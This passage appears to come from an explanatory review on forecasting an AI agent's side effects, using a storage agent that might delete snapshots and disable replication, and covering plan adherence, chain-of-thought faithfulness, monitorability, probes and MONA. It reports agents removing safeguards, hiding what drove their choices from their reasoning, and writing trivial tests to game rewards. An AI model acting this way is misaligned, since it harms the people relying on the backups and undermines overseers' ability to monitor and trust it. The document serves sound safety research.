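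These requirements are strict because the cases where z occurred may be unusual in some hidden way. For example, administrators might unlock replication only on test accounts, where an agent has little to lose by turning it off. Knowing more about the causes helps. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients who already had Z = 1 would be a fair sample, and treatment 1 would do better, at 100% to 50%. Data from several settings where experimenters changed different variables also narrows the range.

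### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under less convenient assumptions. The table gives the lowest possible preference gaps.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a measure related to Y | −0.64 | −0.82 |
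| Z is 1 for 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure works differently in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The second row comes from random sampling, which can miss the extremes. The exact values would be −0.6 and −0.9. The last row holds for any data. An observer who can tell the agent that something has changed, but not how, can't rule out any decision.

In the third row, the agent has learned to pursue something close to Y, and a patient who does well by the observer's measure is assumed to do well by the agent's at least 90% of the time. Bellot and colleagues suggest that such bounds could be informative, but this one could never rule out a decision, because its formula is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, which can't be above zero. The observer would also have to know how often a bad result is good by the agent's measure.

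An agent may reliably choose the better option only when it is better by some margin λ. The observer can then rule out d* only if low(d) exceeds high(d*) by more than λ.

The bounds have other limits that are harder to fix. They assume unlimited data and a system without feedback loops, whereas a storage agent takes many steps and reacts to the result of each. They also don't apply to an agent trained never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility.

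### Two hundred runs with a lock

In the storage case, z is "replication is unlocked", which never happened in the 200 runs. With P(z) = 0, the condition becomes 0 > 1, so the observer can't rule anything out, and the lowest possible gap is −1, the same as with no data.

The number of clean runs is also uninformative because replication was locked, so no agent could have removed both safeguards. All 200 runs would have been clean whatever the agent chose.

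The steps in the logs are more useful. Suppose the agent moved the rarely used data and shut down the idle machines in every run. An agent that takes the largest saving first would have deleted the snapshots, and one that picks pairs at random would have deleted them in about two-thirds of the runs. That leaves an agent that prefers reversible measures, which would keep at least one safeguard even without the lock. If these three methods were the only possibilities, the forecast probability of losing both safeguards would fall from 53% to almost zero.

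But another agent fits the logs equally well. It treats the lock as a sign that the company cares about its backups, and otherwise takes the largest saving first. Suppose the forecaster initially gave this agent a probability of 5% and reduced the other three in proportion, so that the agent preferring reversible measures started at 28.5%. After the 200 runs, the probability of the lock-sensitive agent is 5 / (5 + 28.5), or about 15%, and the forecast probability of losing both safeguards is the same. Another 2,000 locked runs would not change these probabilities, but a single run on a replica without the lock could show which of the two agents the system is.

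In the theorem, "the observer can't rule it out" means that at least one model allows it. A forecaster can still consider that model unlikely, but his estimate then depends on the probability he gave the model beforehand, which he can't check using the locked runs.

The assumption of competence is also doubtful for language-model agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 200 runs by gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, in a grid world where the best move was always known. The researchers used some of the model's 3,194 steps to infer which positions it preferred, then used those preferences to predict other steps. Their predictions were right 45.2% of the time when the model reasoned before moving and 29.2% when they made it move immediately. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it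 anyway, a move that an observer who assumed competence would have ruled out.

### World models in general agents

Bellot and colleagues assume that a world model guides the agent. Researchers have also tried to prove that capable agents must have one. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Richens and Everitt established in 2024 that agents that perform well across many changes to their environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

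Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the agent can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

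√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5, the depth is 201 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.056.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes which it pursues. In the storage case, someone could ask the agent to test the backups 20 times and aim for either at most k successful restores or more than k. If each restore works 95% of the time, a good agent aims for "more than k" when k is 18 or less and for "at most k" when k is 19. The value of k at which it switches reveals the probability that a restore works.

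Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee any accuracy in the recovered model. The model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an imperfect agent knows much about rare events, which is an important gap when predicting side effects. If P is 0.001, the depth is 101 and δ is 0, the permitted error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The chance that a disk fails while replication is off is similarly small. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents don't need a world model.

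Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent meets the theorem's standard everywhere. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses by a fixed rule based on its current state and goal, it will miss any given standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time and certify the agent's model only for the transitions it handles well. An agent may succeed with a completely wrong model of anything its task doesn't depend on. The storage agent must predict prices accurately to reach $7,000, but it can reach that target while being badly wrong about whether a backup will restore.

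*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions, that the agent sees the whole state and that it always acts the same way in the same situation. The new proof requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two goals, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.056 to about 0.087 in the example with depth 201.

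The extension to agents that see only part of the state depends on how people word the goals. In the proof, a goal refers to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve it without noticing. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the true state. For example, an agent given the goal "Make the billing page show $7,000" could achieve it while knowing nothing about the backups.

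### Why a world model does not reveal the goal

Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their own method recovers the world model from behaviour and a goal. It therefore assumes that the agent pursues the goal it is given, which is part of what a forecaster wants to find out.

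Inferring the goal is difficult even when the world model is known. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in a fixed environment. An agent that values every outcome equally, for example, could behave in any way. There are even more possibilities if the agent may also plan badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) models behaviour as the result of a planner turning a reward function into actions. Many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same actions, so even perfect predictions of what the agent will do can't show which combination is correct. An agent that deletes the snapshots may plan well and not care about backups, or it may value backups and plan badly.

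Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* how this ambiguity can arise in training. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals in every training situation. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, it may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If training doesn't favour one capable agent over another, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often.

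Similarly, if both safeguards were locked throughout training, the best actions for "lower the bill" and "lower the bill but keep a backup" would be the same. These actions differ only when the agent can gain something by removing both safeguards.

Researchers can look for situations where the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses game levels of this kind, called "distinguishing" levels. In one game, a mouse collects keys and opens chests. The distinguishing levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys probably gives too much weight to collecting keys. On a level with plenty of chests, carrying that many keys would look like good preparation.

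More observation of the same kind helps only up to a point. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best method for guessing an agent's goal was right 14% of the time when given a tenth of the agent's path and 56% when given all of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify a goal if the observer can design new environments and the agent maximizes utility perfectly, sees everything and generalizes perfectly. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language-model agents. This is one reason to examine plans and internal states as well.

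### Records worth keeping

For each run, the forecaster should record what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Leaving replication on is evidence of how the agent chooses only if it could have turned replication off. He should also record failed attempts. If the agent tried to turn off replication in 30 of the 200 runs and the lock stopped it, the side effect didn't occur in those runs, but the attempts are strong evidence of what will happen without the lock. He should also record who changed a lock or permission and why, so that he can tell whether the unlocked accounts were unusual.

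Success rates are a poor substitute for action logs. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) note that agents with similar success rates can follow different sequences of actions. They compare agents by calculating how likely each is to take the actions in a shared set of recorded runs, which doesn't require running the agent being compared. A forecaster with access to those probabilities could use old storage logs to see which known agent a new one most resembles.

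Everything in the agent's context just before an important decision is also worth saving. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns models to decision points saved from real use and grades what they do next, without rebuilding the environment. The storage company could return the agent to the moment before it chose its measures, and edit the saved text so that replication appears unlocked. This tests only the next step, so it can miss a harmful combination that the agent reaches over several steps.

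Each log needs labels for the model, the task and the harness. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) collected 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks, converted them to one format and grouped them by those three labels. The researchers had 27,803 runs left after removing low-quality runs, dropping groups with fewer than ten runs and sampling from the rest. A large archive may therefore hold few runs comparable with the next run.

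If the company has few logs of its own agent, other models' logs of the same task may help. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a system to predict from an agent's run whether it would succeed. On runs by a model it hadn't seen, the system scored 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained version. This gives the forecaster some reason to prefer another model's logs of cutting storage bills over his own model's logs of unrelated work, though the study predicted success rather than side effects.

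## What plans, stated reasoning and internal states reveal

The 200 locked runs couldn't show whether the agent prefers reversible measures or only leaves the backups alone when it sees a lock, so the forecaster needs more direct evidence of how it chooses. He can examine a plan the agent submits before acting, the reasoning it writes while acting, and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally to produce each word of output.

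### Plans submitted before acting

A plan is most useful for predicting which measures the agent will take. Suppose the company removes the lock and asks for a plan before the agent acts, and the agent proposes to move the rarely used data and then shut down the idle machines. If it does only that, both safeguards stay in place. The plan's value as evidence depends on how often the agent keeps to its plans.

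Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured this for three models on simulated household chores, websites and software repairs. Each model wrote a plan, which the researchers gave to an ordinary agent that picks one action at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every planned step in the stated order. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on one set of websites. Agents generally kept to long plans less often than to short ones, as the results for DeepSeek-V4 show:

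| Steps in the plan | Websites (WebArena) | Websites (Mind2Web) | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 85% | 73% | 33% |
| 4–5 | 69% | 39% | 26% |
| 6–7 | 64% | 31% | 16% |
| 8–10 | 45% | 10% | 21% |
| More than 10 | 25% | 6% | 0% |

The shares are rough estimates. When two people judged 100 of the household runs themselves, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's judgments matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other.

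In the storage case, suppose the agent keeps to a two-step plan in 70% of runs, and that in the other 30% the chance of losing both safeguards is the forecaster's original 53%. His forecast is then 0.3 × 0.53, or about 16%. This may be too low, because an agent is more likely to abandon its plan when a step fails, and *Instrumental Choices* found that agents took far more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked.

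The check by Oota and colleagues also allowed extra actions between the planned steps, so it could miss side effects. An agent that moved the data, turned off replication and then shut down the machines would have passed.

A measure that counts extra actions comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*. They examined 21,120 runs by programming agents, most of which had a plan in their instructions, typically to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Their score has three parts:

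- *coverage*, the share of planned phases that the agent performed
- *order*, the share of planned phases that first occurred in the right order
- *fidelity*, the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were either in the plan or in the run

The overall score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. If the storage agent carries out its two planned measures in order but also turns off replication, its coverage and order are both 1 and its fidelity is 2/3. Its overall score is then about 0.87, which looks good even though the company has lost a safeguard. A forecaster should therefore look at fidelity separately.

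In the study, Devstral-small performed the planned phases in order but added many others, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases (its fidelity was 0.99) but often skipped planned ones. Skipping phases is less worrying for side effects than adding them, unless the skipped phase is a precaution such as testing a backup. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a language-model judge that would catch such an omission, because it counts a skipped step as a failure even if the final result is good.

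Compliance with a plan also depends on the task. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of programming problems, so a rate measured on easy storage accounts may overestimate compliance on a messy account. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations.

A plan can also be too vague to help. "Remove redundant copies" covers both the snapshots and the replication, so the forecaster should ask for a plan that names each object and each change. A plan that reads well shouldn't by itself reassure him. In the household tasks, Oota and colleagues found almost no correlation between a plan's judged quality and the agent's success (0.18 at most).

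### Reasoning written while acting

Most current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it helps to predict the next step. It can also show which features of the situation the choice depends on, and therefore what the agent will do if those features change. In the storage logs, "replication is locked, so I should leave the backups alone" would suggest that the agent is the one whose choice depends on the lock.

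This works only if the reasoning mentions what drove the choice. Researchers often test this by planting a hint. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding a sentence that says a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

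*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. It compares the model's reasoning with the answer the user sees.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |

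The hint was missing from the reasoning in about 12% of cases and from the answer in about 67%. The rates varied a lot between models and kinds of hint.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the forecaster can learn from the storage logs. He had given the lock-sensitive agent a probability of about 15%. Suppose he reads the reasoning from one run and finds no mention of the lock. If a lock-sensitive agent leaves the lock out of its reasoning 12% of the time, and the other agent never mentions it, the probability falls to 0.15 × 0.12 / (0.15 × 0.12 + 0.85), or about 2%. If he can read only the agent's closing message, it falls to about 11%. The other 199 logs add less than they seem to, because an agent that omits the lock once may omit it every time. The rates also come from models answering questions, and could be higher or lower for an agent working in a cloud account.

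One problem with the hint test is that a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. Suppose a model picks an option 10% of the time without the hint and 40% of the time with it. It would have given about a quarter of its hinted answers anyway, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. A professor's opinion, for example, might lead a model to reconsider an option, find a good argument for it and write down only that argument. This is a fair defence of the model's honesty, though the paper's experiments used only small models. It helps a forecaster less, because the forecaster needs to know that the opinion mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026), in its review of earlier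 work, similarly notes that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors. The review also describes tests in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. If none of these changes affects the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

Some researchers now measure *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can infer something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests developed by Guan and colleagues in 2025, in which the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer. There are three designs:

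- An *intervention* test changes the input and asks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In the storage case, someone could add a recommendation to turn off replication.
- A *process* test asks whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task, such as checking which machines are idle.
- An *outcome-property* test asks whether the monitor can predict some property of the result, such as whether the agent will remove a safeguard.

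The outcome-property test is closest to a forecast of side effects. Its score is the geometric mean of how often the monitor detects the property when it is present and how often it reports no property when it is absent. With rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the score is √0.54, or about 0.73. A monitor that never reports the property scores zero, however rare the property is.

Monitorability can change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

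A more direct test is whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, which researchers call *simulatability*. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanation of its answer to a related question. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusions were the same for reasoning traces as for explanations written for users.

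This is encouraging, but the predictor's skill affects the result. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used as the predictor can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the answer from the question alone. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation partly corrects for this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes that comparison using both people and language models as predictors.

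### What internal states contain

Activations can help show what an agent believes about its surroundings, which its plans and stated reasoning may not reveal. For example, the storage agent may think another copy of the snapshots exists but never write this down.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how much of this kind of information researchers can recover. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a target. The researchers trained *probes*, small programs that predict something about the situation from the model's activations. One probe predicted whether each square held the agent, the target, a wall or open space.

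The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a simpler linear probe identified only 39% on medium-sized grids. The recovered maps were blurred, often with several neighbouring squares marked as the target. Even on a 15 × 15 grid, though, the probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the target were less than two steps off on average. It recovered walls less well.

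The maps helped explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. In those cases, the agent may have been pursuing the target sensibly with a faulty picture of where things were. Chance accounts for some of that 58%, since on an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the target.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. These are its success rates with activations from before and after the model wrote its reasoning:

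| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the model's next move easier to read from its activations, but made its longer plan harder to read. The accuracy of the maps also fell from about 75% to 60%. A forecaster predicting where a run is heading should therefore look at the activations both before and after the model reasons. Even then, a 7% chance of getting five moves right is far too low to predict which pair of measures a storage agent will take.

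A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the target was in a different place. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They concluded that the link between the internal maps and the behaviour remains to be established.

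Probes can also be hard to use in practice. The probe for plans needed 3,000 example runs with known results, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model activations that a probe reads.

### Keys that open nothing

Some grids in the goal-directedness study also had keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent had to fetch a key first, and it reached the target in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key.

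A third kind of grid had two equally short paths to the target, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the target in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on matching grids without the key. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could be due to chance. The study doesn't report how often the agent took the same path when there was no key on it, so the 67% is hard to interpret exactly.

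The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override this association. If so, collecting the key looks like a subgoal but serves no purpose. A forecaster who lists only subgoals that help the agent, for example by working backwards from the endpoint, would miss it.

In the storage case, the agent might rename files, reorganize folders or close old user accounts because these steps are often part of a clean-up, even though none of them lowers the bill. Liu and colleagues found similar behavior in programming agents, which fell back on workflows learned in training when they had no plan. The forecaster should therefore add familiar routines to his list. He can also put the equivalent of a useless key in a replica of the account, such as a folder called "old – to archive" that costs nothing to store, and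 count how often the agent touches it.

The 17% comes from one fairly small model on simple grids, so the example shows that useless subgoals occur but is weak evidence of how often they would occur in a cloud account.

### Making the process easier to predict

One way a company can reduce the need for prediction is to have software enforce the agent's plan. When Oota and colleagues used a program to give DeepSeek-V4 the steps of a plan in order, its success rate on household tasks rose from 48% to 84% with plans divided into subgoals. It rose to 92% with a method that tries several plans and keeps the best attempt, but in a live account the rejected attempts would leave their changes behind. To limit side effects, the software would also have to block any change that isn't in the plan.

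Another option is to train models to explain themselves better. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation by how well someone else can use it to predict the model's behaviour. An explanation such as "I never remove the last working backup" would score well if the agent behaved accordingly.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, developers can also choose whether to reward results or individual steps. Rewarding results is simpler, but it reinforces whatever led to a good score. Uesato and colleagues proposed feedback on each step in a 2022 paper on maths word problems, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. This feedback is meant to teach a model a process that people approve of, rather than any process that gives the right answer.

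According to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, this isn't enough if each step also gets credit for later rewards. The agent then learns steps that look good and also set up a high score later, possibly in a way nobody intended. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action a in state s to maximize

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this with

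rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long strategies, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Another copy of the model gave each test a score of 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. This score did not measure how well the tests covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 for each character.

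After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training had learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Sorting the list would have taken eight more characters and lowered its score by 0.016 points. The same code would have failed every test if the ten lists had been unsorted, so the trivial tests were a subgoal that helped the agent only at the next step.

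The MONA agent received the same grades and scores, but its test-writing got no credit for how the code did later. It wrote more varied tests and code that actually sorted the list. Its training score was lower than the other agent's, but it did better on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen. However, the grader would also have given full marks to ten copies of one correct test. MONA only removed the reason to write such copies. The model wrote varied tests because of its existing habits, so a forecaster would still need to know those habits.

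MONA protects against strategies that need two or more steps together to get the reward. In the storage case, deleting snapshots and turning off replication each lower the bill on their own. If the overseer approves of both, a MONA agent will learn to do both. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent harmful single steps, and they recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. A MONA agent could also still pursue long strategies that it learned some other way. Ngo raised a related objection in 2020, that a model given short-sighted training might learn to plan ahead internally anyway.

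The method can also lower performance. In a second experiment, an agent was supposed to decide on loans without considering nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that, while the agent with ordinary training scored higher by using nationality. Losing those points was acceptable because earning them required using nationality. But a MONA agent would also struggle to find something like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that the method was probably unnecessary for the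 systems of the time.

A MONA agent's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. With a perfect overseer, it would learn the best possible policy. On a small version of the grid with boxes and a camera, it learned to push in a single box, as intended, when the approval was accurate. As the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, but those that optimized over too many steps blocked the camera again.

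The overseer has to judge each step before seeing how it turns out. When the researchers instead based approval in the loan experiment on the decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the agent again learned to let nationality influence the result. For the storage agent, the overseer has to estimate how deleting a snapshot would affect the company's chance of restoring its files before the agent deletes it.

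## Projecting the consequences of each subgoal

Once the forecaster expects the agent to turn off replication, he still has to work out what the company would lose.

### Following the dependencies

After listing the subgoals by working backwards from the endpoint, the forecaster works forwards from each one to find its consequences. He writes down what the agent would change directly, then everything that relies on it, then everything that relies on those things. He stops following a branch when nothing else depends on it or when he reaches an effect that somebody would care about. For each effect, he notes when it would appear and whether anyone could still undo it by then.

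Suppose the cloud provider keeps the second copy of the company's data for seven days after replication stops, then deletes it. The forecaster's map for turning off replication might look like this:

| What depends on replication | What happens to it | When | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second copy | It stops receiving new data | At once | Yes, by turning replication on again |
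| The same copy, later | The provider deletes it | After seven days | Only by copying everything again |
| A weekly sales report that reads the second copy | It shows old figures, then fails | Next Monday | Yes, but people may have acted on the old figures |
| Switching to the second location in an emergency | New data is missing at first, then all of it | When the main location fails | No |
| A contract that promises a customer two copies | The company breaches it | After seven days | Not for the days already missed |

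The agent's log would record only that it turned off replication. The change is easy to reverse for the first week but much harder after that, so a forecaster who labels it "reversible" should also say until what date.

The company can find some of these dependencies in its access logs, which list the programs that read the second copy. The logs have to go back far enough to include the job that runs least often. A week of logs would include the sales report but could miss a program that runs at the end of each quarter. The forecaster can also turn replication off in a replica of the account, but this shows only what fails during the test. The contract isn't in the account, so he has to ask the sales team about it.

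Delayed effects are easy to miss because the action often looks helpful at the time. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a Python project running. The project needs a different version of Python, so the agent changes the system-wide version. The project now works, but the package manager and other important services break because they relied on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

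To select test tasks with long-term risks, Chen and colleagues asked whether an action makes later problems harder to detect, replaces the real objective with the agent's own measure of success, creates a security risk that nobody can see yet, or makes it harder for people to review and correct the agent's work. Applying the first question adds a consequence to the map above. If an alert warns staff when the second copy falls behind, turning off replication may silence the alert, and the sales team would then get old figures without warning.

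The probability of an effect depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Suppose the main location has a 0.01% chance of failing during the agent's 24-hour run. At the same daily rate, the chance that it fails over a year without replication is about 3.6%.

The forecaster should redo the map for combinations of subgoals, since each safeguard covers for the loss of the other.

### How errors build up

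A projection with many steps can go wrong even if the predictor is usually right about each one. If a predictor gets 95% of steps right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a whole 20-step path right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Its chance of having made no errors drops below one half at the 14th step. With 99% accuracy, that wouldn't happen until the 69th step.

Errors often aren't independent, so a predictor that gets 95% of steps right on average could get anywhere from 0% to 95% of whole paths right. It gets 95% of paths right if all its errors fall on the other 5%, where it gets every step wrong, and none right if it makes exactly one mistake on every path.

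Real predictors do better than 36% if their mistakes cluster in a few unusual accounts, and worse if the 95% accuracy was measured in short tests and later steps are harder to predict. For example, if accuracy starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point at each step, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is only about 4%.

Some errors in predicting an agent's steps don't affect the final state. Suppose the forecaster expects the agent to move the old data and then shut down the idle machines. If the agent does these in the reverse order, the forecaster has got two steps wrong, but the account still ends up in the state he predicted.

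By observing the account again, the forecaster can replace a predicted state with the real one. If he checks it after every five steps, he has a 77% chance of predicting each group of five correctly. His chance of getting all four groups right is still 36%, but a mistake in the first group no longer carries over into his predictions for the second.

### Testing whether a long task is harder than its parts

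The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to get every stage of a task right. A forecaster who has only tested an agent on short jobs needs to know whether multiplying those results gives a fair estimate for a long one. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out:

1. Divide the task into stages and write a pass condition for each before running anything.
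2. Start the agent at each stage from a correct state, and measure how often it passes.
3. Multiply these pass rates to get the expected success rate for the whole task.
4. Let the same agent do the whole task from the beginning, and measure the observed success rate.

They call the difference between the two rates, on a logarithmic scale, the *horizon residual*:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

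In the paper's example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. Its expected success rate on the whole task is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so an actual rate of 41% would not suggest any special difficulty with long tasks. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the residual, which is the natural log of the expected rate divided by the actual rate, is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. Something about doing the repairs in sequence has made success about a quarter as likely as expected. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better than expected, perhaps because it notices and corrects its own mistakes.

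A positive residual can have different causes. The agent's earlier edits may have damaged the code, or a long message history may have distracted the agent. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by repairing the code between stages or clearing the history.

ChainSWE, a benchmark cited by Peng and colleagues, tests how an agent's earlier code changes affect its later bug fixes. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each bug started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the failures in the second case (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. This is good evidence that an agent's earlier work can make its later work harder, at least in programming.

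The residual can also be quite uncertain. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 of the whole task, the paper's approximate formula gives a standard error of about 0.45 for the 1.41, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from less than twofold to tenfold. The residual also depends on how people divide the task into stages. Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out their full procedure, so nobody yet knows how large the residual usually is.

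For side effects, a stage should count as passed only if the agent completes it without an unauthorized change. Suppose the storage task has four stages and the agent passes each one 97% of the time. The expected pass rate for the whole task is then about 89%. If only 75% of full runs are free of unauthorized changes, a forecast based on the short tests would put the chance of a side effect at about 11% when it is 25%.

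### The limit on predicting details

Even a perfect understanding of how something works may not be enough to predict its path. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how soon prediction fails for a ball bouncing between three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and neighbouring disks are 5 cm apart.

Imagine two balls travelling towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance from each other. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions, so they drift apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least

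2L / R = 5

If two balls start 10⁻¹⁰ m apart, about the width of an atom, they are 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m apart after 12 bounces, or about 2.4 cm. One ball could then hit the centre of a disk that the other misses completely. Nobody can measure the ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom, so nobody can predict its path for more than about 12 bounces. Heninger assumes a flat, frictionless table and an exactly known initial velocity, so the ball's path on a real table would be harder to predict.

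Better instruments extend the forecast only slightly. If someone measures the ball's starting position to within 0.1 mm, the error is larger than the disk after four bounces. Making the measurement a million times more precise adds eight or nine bounces. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is the ball's exact starting position.

Professional pinball players still win consistently. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. Catching the ball removes the accumulated uncertainty, much as looking at the account does for the forecaster. Frequent correction can often replace long-range prediction, so Heninger's conclusion that people can't plan a consistently good strategy around motion they can't predict is too strong as a general rule. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the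 related objection that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because the same reasoning would apply to humans.

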